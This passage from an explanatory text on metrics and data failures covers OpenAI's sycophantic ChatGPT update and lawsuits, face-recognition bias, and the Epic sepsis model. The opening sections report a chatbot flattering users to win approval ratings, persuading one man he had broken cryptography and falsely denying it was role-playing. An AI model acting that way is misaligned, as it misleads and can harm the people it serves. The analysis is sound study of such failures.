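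OpenAI's tests did not stop the update. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

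The company therefore had to choose between good figures and the unease of a few testers. It chose the figures and later called this "the wrong call". It had trusted the figures too much. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product. Clicks of the same kind had helped to train the update, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the tests. As with the hospital's cost data, the test had the same flaw as the training signal.

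OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. In terms of the three levels of specification, the ideal was sound on this point, but the reward signals and their weights departed from it, and no test compared the model's behaviour with the ideal.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle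 changes. In its first statement it had said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

### The states' lawsuits

In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers (Friedman, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, 2025). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

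The suits cover suicides, violence, medical advice and children's data as well as sycophancy. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an accident, but in a complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) calls it a feature that the company designed to keep people talking, because longer conversations bring more training data and paid subscriptions. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states also present it as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase use and build dependency.

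One of Florida's examples is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and began chatting with ChatGPT about mathematics. According to the complaint, the chatbot persuaded him over several weeks that he had broken modern cryptography, and when he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him that it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that in these conversations ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no".

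The second figure is weak evidence, since "yes" is the right answer to many questions. The Brooks conversations are much stronger evidence that the behaviour can do serious harm, though they don't show what OpenAI intended. The company quickly withdrew the April update, which suggests it did not want a model that flattered people so openly. But it had released that model because users liked it, and a company that rewards approval can end up with a manipulative product even if nobody asked for one.

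OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. In its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and called for industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. All of the incidents in the suits may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. These measures address who uses the chatbot and for how long, so they don't show whether it now flatters adults less.

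Besides money, the states are asking courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. Judges may therefore have to consider how a company should measure how good an answer is.

### Why companies still use clicks and ratings

Clicks and ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, and they come from the people the system is supposed to serve. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even in the Twitter audit, users liked the engagement feed slightly better overall. A developer that ignored these signals would have to rely on its own idea of what users ought to want.

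Ranking tweets by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it and did not show people more tweets from their own side. That rule adds a judgement about what is good for society to what users asked for, and someone has to justify that judgement.

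How much harm a flawed measure does also depends on the kind of error in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the simple model

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent, follow the normal bell curve and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores two points above average on M will then be, on average, one point above average on G. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but choosing answers with higher scores still helps. If very large errors are much more common than the bell curve allows, and more common than equally large differences in G, the highest scores come mostly from error. Among those top scores, the paper shows, a higher M can go with a lower G.

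Defenders of ratings can be right about ordinary answers but wrong about those from a system heavily trained on them. Ratings are probably safest for finding bad answers, which people notice, and riskiest as a target to maximise. A user told that their café plan is brilliant will click thumbs-up today, and may discover the problem with the rent only a year later.

### Several measures and a human judgement

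Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics at once, without combining them into a single score, because many measures are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. The telecoms company SoftBank measured performance over three different time horizons. OpenAI lacked this kind of check when it relied on short-term feedback. Thomas and Uminsky also want teams to combine numbers with qualitative accounts, since no team can know in advance everything it will need to measure. Finally, they want the people most affected to help choose the metrics. For a chatbot, these could include users' families, who don't get to rate its responses.

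This is sensible advice, but OpenAI was already following some of it. It had several reward signals, several kinds of test and experts who talked to the model. But during training it combined the signals into one score, which Thomas and Uminsky warn against and reinforcement learning usually requires. And when the testers' impressions conflicted with the figures, OpenAI went with the figures. A team that uses several measures therefore needs to decide, before it sees the results, which measures can stop a launch.

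OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is a partial step towards this. But testers will sometimes dislike a good update, and a company that stops whenever anyone feels uneasy will release very little. A vague worry is more useful if the team can turn it into a test. With the café plan, testers could ask for an opinion twice, once as the owner and once as a stranger thinking of investing, and see whether the chatbot treats the rent as a smaller problem when the owner asks. The team would have to keep that test out of training, or the chatbot might learn to pass it while still flattering people in other ways.

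## What happens when the data leave out the people the system is used on?

A model can have a sensible target and still fail people whose cases are missing from its data. Sometimes the data contain few people from a certain group. Sometimes they contain the right people but in better conditions than those of daily use, such as in sharper photographs. Sometimes they cover only the cases an institution chose to look into, so they leave out the kinds of cases it tends to overlook.

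### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. They first examined two photo collections that researchers used as benchmarks and found that 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into lighter and darker halves.

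In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8%, 34.7% and 34.5% respectively. None got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits. These were of consistent quality and showed people with both lighter and darker skin. The pattern was the same, and everyone Microsoft's product misclassified in that group was a darker-skinned woman. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers could only infer that it contained few such faces.

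Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Publicity probably helped, since the companies named in the first audit did better than the other two.

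### How an average hides a failing group

Microsoft's software got 93.7% of the portraits right. An overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test. The table shows how much each group contributed to Microsoft's 6.3% error rate, and what the overall rate would have been if the test had had the same mix of people as IJB-A, one of the two older benchmarks, and each group's error rate had stayed the same.

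| Group | Error rate | Share of new test | Adds to overall error | Share of IJB-A | Would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 21.3% | 4.4 points | 4.4% | 0.9 points |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 25.0% | 1.5 points | 16.0% | 1.0 points |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0.4 points | 20.2% | 0.3 points |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 30.3% | 0.0 points | 59.4% | 0.0 points |
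| Everyone | | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 2.2% |

With the older mix of people in the test, the same software would appear almost 98% accurate but would still misclassify one in five darker-skinned women. A group that makes up 1% of a test can add at most one percentage point to the overall error rate, even if the software misclassifies every member.

Reporting results by group helps only if the groups are the right ones and large enough. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Reporting only the first two figures would have hidden the third. Results for small groups are also unreliable. If software fails on 10% of a group and the test includes 20 of its members, there is a 12% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times) that the test will show no errors.

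### Face recognition now

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which is used to identify people. In a police search, the software compares a photograph of an unknown person with every face in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. A false positive is a match to the wrong person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, it found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Accuracy has since improved greatly. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes putting his 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked that portrait first even when they searched with a photograph of him in profile.

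Large differences between groups remain, however. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an example in which false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the Eastern European rate. With one algorithm, though, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so gaps this large are avoidable.

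These ratios depend partly on who is in the database. Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and N the number of people it compares. The chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small. Grother gives an example with two groups whose members the software confuses only with each other. One group has 20,000 people in the database and an f of 1 in 100,000. The other has 80,000 people and an f of 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for people from each group produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

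NIST's database had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but by this formula that difference explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap. It had fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the factor of 19 probably understates how easily the software mistook one West African woman for another. The formula does not fit every algorithm, and NIST warns that its ratios do not apply to other databases.

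Unrepresentative training data are a likely cause of false matches. NIST explains on its *FRTE Demographics* page that a group's scores can be too high if the training images included too few of its members. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Missed matches more often come from poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin.

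### Police searches in Britain

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software the police use. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

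When the software ranked everyone in the database, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a ranking always has someone at the top, even if the person being searched for is not in the database. Police can set a threshold so that the software returns only faces with a high enough score, and how many false positives it returns depends heavily on that threshold.

| Threshold | Finds the right person | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
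|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 2.7% overall but almost 10% for Black women. The groups were the same size in the database, so group size there cannot explain the gap. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives, but the software then found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones.

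A false positive mainly threatens the person in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The risk also depends on whom the police search for. If they searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, most searches would be for men, and at a threshold of 0.7 the share of Black women among people wrongly ranked as the top match would fall from 37% to 9%. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

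Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* used internal documents to show that police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, the higher threshold lost few true matches, but the volunteers' photographs were much clearer than most security footage.

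Officials would not tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reached that rate, and the gap between groups at those thresholds was large. The ICO, the privacy regulator, had not heard about the bias until the week before it responded with its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

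The software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and planned to test it in police work in early 2026. The new algorithm found every person it should have and produced no false positives in any group when tested over a range of thresholds in the laboratory, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The bias in police searches by 2025 was therefore partly due to a failure to replace old software.

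### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A still from the security video showed him in a cap, with his face dim and partly hidden. The Michigan State Police searched for the face in a database of about 49 million photographs. The results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a suburb of the city. According to his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, Williams was only the ninth most likely match.

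A detective showed a line-up of six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020, officers handcuffed him on his front lawn in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. One of his lawyers said the police had never asked whether he had an alibi. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that he was not the man. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

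The model wrongly ranked an innocent man highly. Its builders could expect such errors, because a police search usually returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak their scores. Grother points out that such a search has a false alarm rate of 100% if the culprit is not in the database. Very small or blurred images can also raise the scores of pairs of strangers.

The police then treated a weak lead as an identification. The line-up added little evidence, because the software had already selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with the same video. A less biased algorithm might have lowered the risk to Williams, but the same procedure could have led police to another innocent man.

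The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, as of March 2026. Most of the people arrested were Black. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, and others have probably gone unreported. In one of the documented cases, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a face recognition search using a grainy picture of a hooded man whose face was partly covered.

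Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. It also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

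The British safeguard is weaker on this point. A trained operator and then an investigator compare the faces by eye before looking for other evidence. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that people are often less accurate at this than the software and may be unable to correct its mistakes, which tend to occur in the hardest cases. Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as a phone record, is a much better check than comparing the same two pictures again.

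### From the study to the clinic

Medicine also relies on evidence from people who differ from many of its patients. *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 scores and rules that doctors use to decide, for instance, who needs a scan. Among participants whose details the studies reported, 73% were White and 55% were male. About half of the investigators worked in North America and almost a third in Europe.

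Whether a figure of 73% White is a problem depends on which patients the rule is used on. It would be too low for a rule used only in Finnish hospitals and far too high for one meant for patients worldwide. The figure also doesn't show that any particular rule is inaccurate for other patients; somebody would have to test that. The review found another possible gap in the 26% of instruments whose development involved following up patients. People who move often or can't take time off work are harder to follow, so they may be missing from the results even if they joined the study.

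Even a model that works equally well for everyone in a study can fail in an ordinary clinic. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. On existing photographs, it correctly classified more than 90% of cases with the disease and more than 90% of those without it. Thailand had far too few eye specialists for its millions of people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the system could give a result in minutes.

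*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how the system was used in eleven Thai clinics, based on visits and interviews with nurses. A good photograph of the retina requires a dark room so that the pupil opens wide, but only two clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. The developers had designed the system to reject poor images rather than risk a wrong answer, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months.

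When the system rejected a picture, the study's rules required nurses to refer the patient to a specialist, often at a distant hospital, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease in the picture. Some nurses warned patients about the possible trip and discouraged them from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads while patients waited.

Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the system rejects the photographs of 21, and it correctly flags 90% of the other 79. It then finds 71 of the 100, though a detection rate calculated only from usable photographs would still be 90%. Whether the 21 patients with rejected photographs get a diagnosis depends mostly on whether they can make the journey.

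The rooms were too bright for good photographs, and training the model on more Thai eyes would not have fixed that. The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist could review rejected images alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel. The model seems to have worked in Thailand when the pictures were good enough. In a later study of 7,651 patients in Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that it identified 91% of those with sight-threatening disease.

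### When the records show only where someone looked

A hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how such decisions determine which cases have a label.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women come to a hospital with chest pain, and 60 in each group have a blocked artery. Doctors suspect heart disease more readily in men.

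| | Patients | Have a blockage | Tested | Blockages found | Blockages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 60 | 150 | 45 | 15 |
| Women | 500 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 45 |

The true risk is 12% for both men and women. If a team counts everyone without a positive test as healthy, the risk appears to be 9% for men and 3% for women. If the team uses only tested patients, it appears to be 30% for both, because doctors tested the people who looked most ill. The records do not contain the true figure, so a test on held-out records would not reveal the mistake. Rotterdam had a similar problem when it trained a welfare fraud model on people it had already investigated.

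The problem can get worse when a model's predictions determine where the institution looks next. For example, a city might have two districts, North and South, each with 100 drug offences a week. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol discovers two offences a week wherever it goes. Because of past habits, the records contain 60 offences from North and 40 from South. A program sends eight patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime and two to the other.

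| | Patrols (North, South) | Offences discovered (North, South) | Total on record (North, South) | North's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60, 40 | 60% |
| Week 1 | 8, 2 | 16, 4 | 76, 44 | 63% |
| Week 2 | 8, 2 | 16, 4 | 92, 48 | 66% |
| Week 10 | 8, 2 | 16, 4 | 220, 80 | 73% |

North's share keeps rising towards 80%, although the two districts have equal crime. The program also looks accurate, because North records more crime every week, as predicted. A milder rule that divides patrols in proportion to past records would send six to North and four to South. Those patrols would find 12 and 8 offences, so North's share would stay at its original 60% indefinitely.

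The best-known published results on this loop come from simulations. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to districts where they already made many drug arrests, and would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar levels. Oakland's police did not act on these predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how such a loop can keep reinforcing itself. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the effect in the model but did not remove it.

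Evidence from real patrols is less alarming, though it only compares the algorithm with human analysts. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which patrols followed an algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's on others. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had helped to found the company that sold the algorithm. The trial suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than human planning did, but the analysts had also worked from police records.

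In the invented city, the bias can be corrected by dividing the offences found in each district by the number of patrols sent there. North's 16 offences from eight patrols and South's 4 from two both equal two per patrol, so the districts correctly come out equal. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar correction. It works only if police keep visiting both districts, and real patrols may be better at finding offences in some places than in others, which would skew the comparison.

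### When more data help, and what they cost

Collecting more data works best when a group is missing and the labels are sound. The follow-up to Gender Shades is encouraging, and Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, although it had also changed other parts of its system. The Federation of American Scientists expects better data to reduce bias in face recognition but not to eliminate it soon. Training sets of millions of web images are hard to examine, and researchers do not yet know which facial features cause the differences in accuracy.

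More data help much less if they come from the same flawed process. Another million arrest records from North would increase the confidence of the city's program in its predictions without making them more accurate. The same applies to adding more CVs scored by prejudiced raters, as in Suresh and Guttag's example.

The people developers most need to add to their data may have good reason to refuse. In 2019, IBM released a collection of almost a million faces to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and NBC News found that many of the people in them did not know their pictures had been used. The same year, the New York Daily News reported that Google contractors seeking scans of darker-skinned faces had approached homeless people in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards. Some of the workers said managers had told them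 to hide the purpose of the scans.

Testing for bias raises privacy problems too. The National Physical Laboratory's 401 volunteers gave informed consent, but about 116,000 others were included in its test because London's police had photographed them in custody. Better representation in the data can also make a group easier to watch. A Black woman gains from software that no longer confuses her with a suspect, but she may not want police to be able to identify her at a protest.

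To correct selective records, an institution has to collect data on people it wouldn't normally check. A hospital could offer a safe test to a random sample of patients whom doctors consider low risk, and with their consent this may be worth the expense. Police could get a similar sample by stopping people at random, but each stop would burden someone they had no reason to suspect.

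## What happens when nobody tests the system where it is used?

A hospital can test a prediction tool on its own patients at little risk by letting the tool score them for a few months without showing anyone the scores. But health systems commonly adopt tools for predicting sepsis without validating them first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). One of these tools, the Epic Sepsis Model, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

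Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or are discharged to a hospice (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*). Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable.

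### How the model spread

Epic Systems makes the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that reads each record every 15 to 20 minutes and scores the patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. In the model's information sheet, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

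The model was easy to adopt because it ran inside software the hospitals already had, and Epic did not charge for it. In July 2021 the news site STAT found that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis model. Even so, paying for adoption encourages hospitals to switch a model on without encouraging them to check it.

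### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | Total |
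|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Most of the sepsis patients it flagged got antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 did not, which is one for every 38 flagged patients that staff would have had to assess.

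Epic counted the 183 as a success, because staff might otherwise have missed them. It called the test hypothetical, because the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It also said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ordinary doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But a higher threshold would have made the model miss more cases than the 67% it already missed, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC. Epic's point about tuning was better, as its second model later suggested. MedCity News (2021) reports that the company also cited a University of Colorado study in which the model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score.

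The main dispute was about how to label cases of sepsis. Epic had identified past cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways and that clinicians miss some cases. A model trained on such labels learns to predict whom doctors will treat and bill for sepsis. The Michigan team counted diagnosis codes only when they were accompanied by clinical signs such as organ damage, and it also used a public health definition of sepsis.

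Singh accused Epic of measuring something else, not of miscalculating. A later result fits this explanation. Another team tested the same model against diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### Warnings that come after the doctor knows

A correct alert is of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis. Before a patient meets the formal criteria, doctors have often ordered treatment or tests, which may include antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases,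 at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the late predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

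By the strictest count, the model was slightly worse than guessing.

Suppose a patient arrives at eight in the morning with a fever. At ten a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders appear in the record, the patient's score jumps at a quarter past ten, and at noon the patient meets the formal criteria. If a test counts every prediction before noon, the model gets credit for almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. Antibiotics were in fact one of the model's inputs.

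Early prediction is also harder for any model, because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, leaving out doctors' orders. When they excluded the late predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the Epic model's drop is therefore due to the difficulty of the task, and the rest is probably due to its reliance on what doctors had already done. All the patients were at one medical centre, so the size of the drop could differ elsewhere.

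Patients can meet the formal criteria for sepsis long after clinicians would have started treating them. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. Sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller. But a model that predicts Sepsis-3 three hours ahead may still alert doctors to sepsis they already know about.

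### Data leakage

Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. Data leakage in general means that a model's results benefit from information it would not have by the time somebody needed the prediction. In the simplest case, information from the test data reaches the model during training.

For example, a team wants to predict which patients will return to hospital, and its records contain five stays for each patient. It puts a random 80% of the stays into the training data and tests the model on the rest. For any stay in the test, the chance that the training data include at least one of the same patient's other four stays is

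1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

If a patient's stays fall on both sides of the train-test split, the model can score well by recognising patients it has already seen, which will not help it with new ones. The team could prevent this by keeping all of a patient's stays on the same side.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. One kind of leakage is an input that gives away the answer, such as a patient's use of blood pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars, in which complex machine learning models had seemed to do much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. Because they looked for fields with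 known problems, their survey shows that leakage is widespread but not what share of all papers it affects.

The sepsis case is less clear-cut than these. The Epic model could legitimately use an order for antibiotics, because the order was in the record when the model calculated its score. The mistake was to credit the model with detecting sepsis that clinicians already suspected.

### Other hospitals and later years

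*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Its pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, well below Epic's range. Only three studies contributed to that figure, and all three tested the first version of the model. Two are the Michigan studies, which overlap in time and so probably include many of the same patients. The third covers nine hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The pooled figure is therefore rough, but every result was below Epic's range.

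The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, occurring in about 12% of stays. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* links the model's poorer results to hospitals with sicker patients and more sepsis, which have the most to gain from a good warning.

A model can also get worse at a hospital where it once did well. This performance drift can follow any distribution shift, such as the arrival of a new disease. Sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 reached the United States, even though the hospitals had fewer patients than usual because they had cancelled planned operations, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally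 well. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could therefore have missed the change, though its nurses would have noticed the extra alerts.

Halamka and Cerrato mention a separate STAT analysis in which the algorithm's predictive value declined over time. A hospital can detect such a decline only by repeating its test. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the accuracy of Epic's second model at their own hospitals every week for more than five months and found no drift.

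Once staff see the alerts, such tests become harder to interpret. Sepsis-3 treats an infection as suspected when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient is recorded as having sepsis and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for the second model. They think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

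### The second version

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to the Sepsis-3 definition and let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

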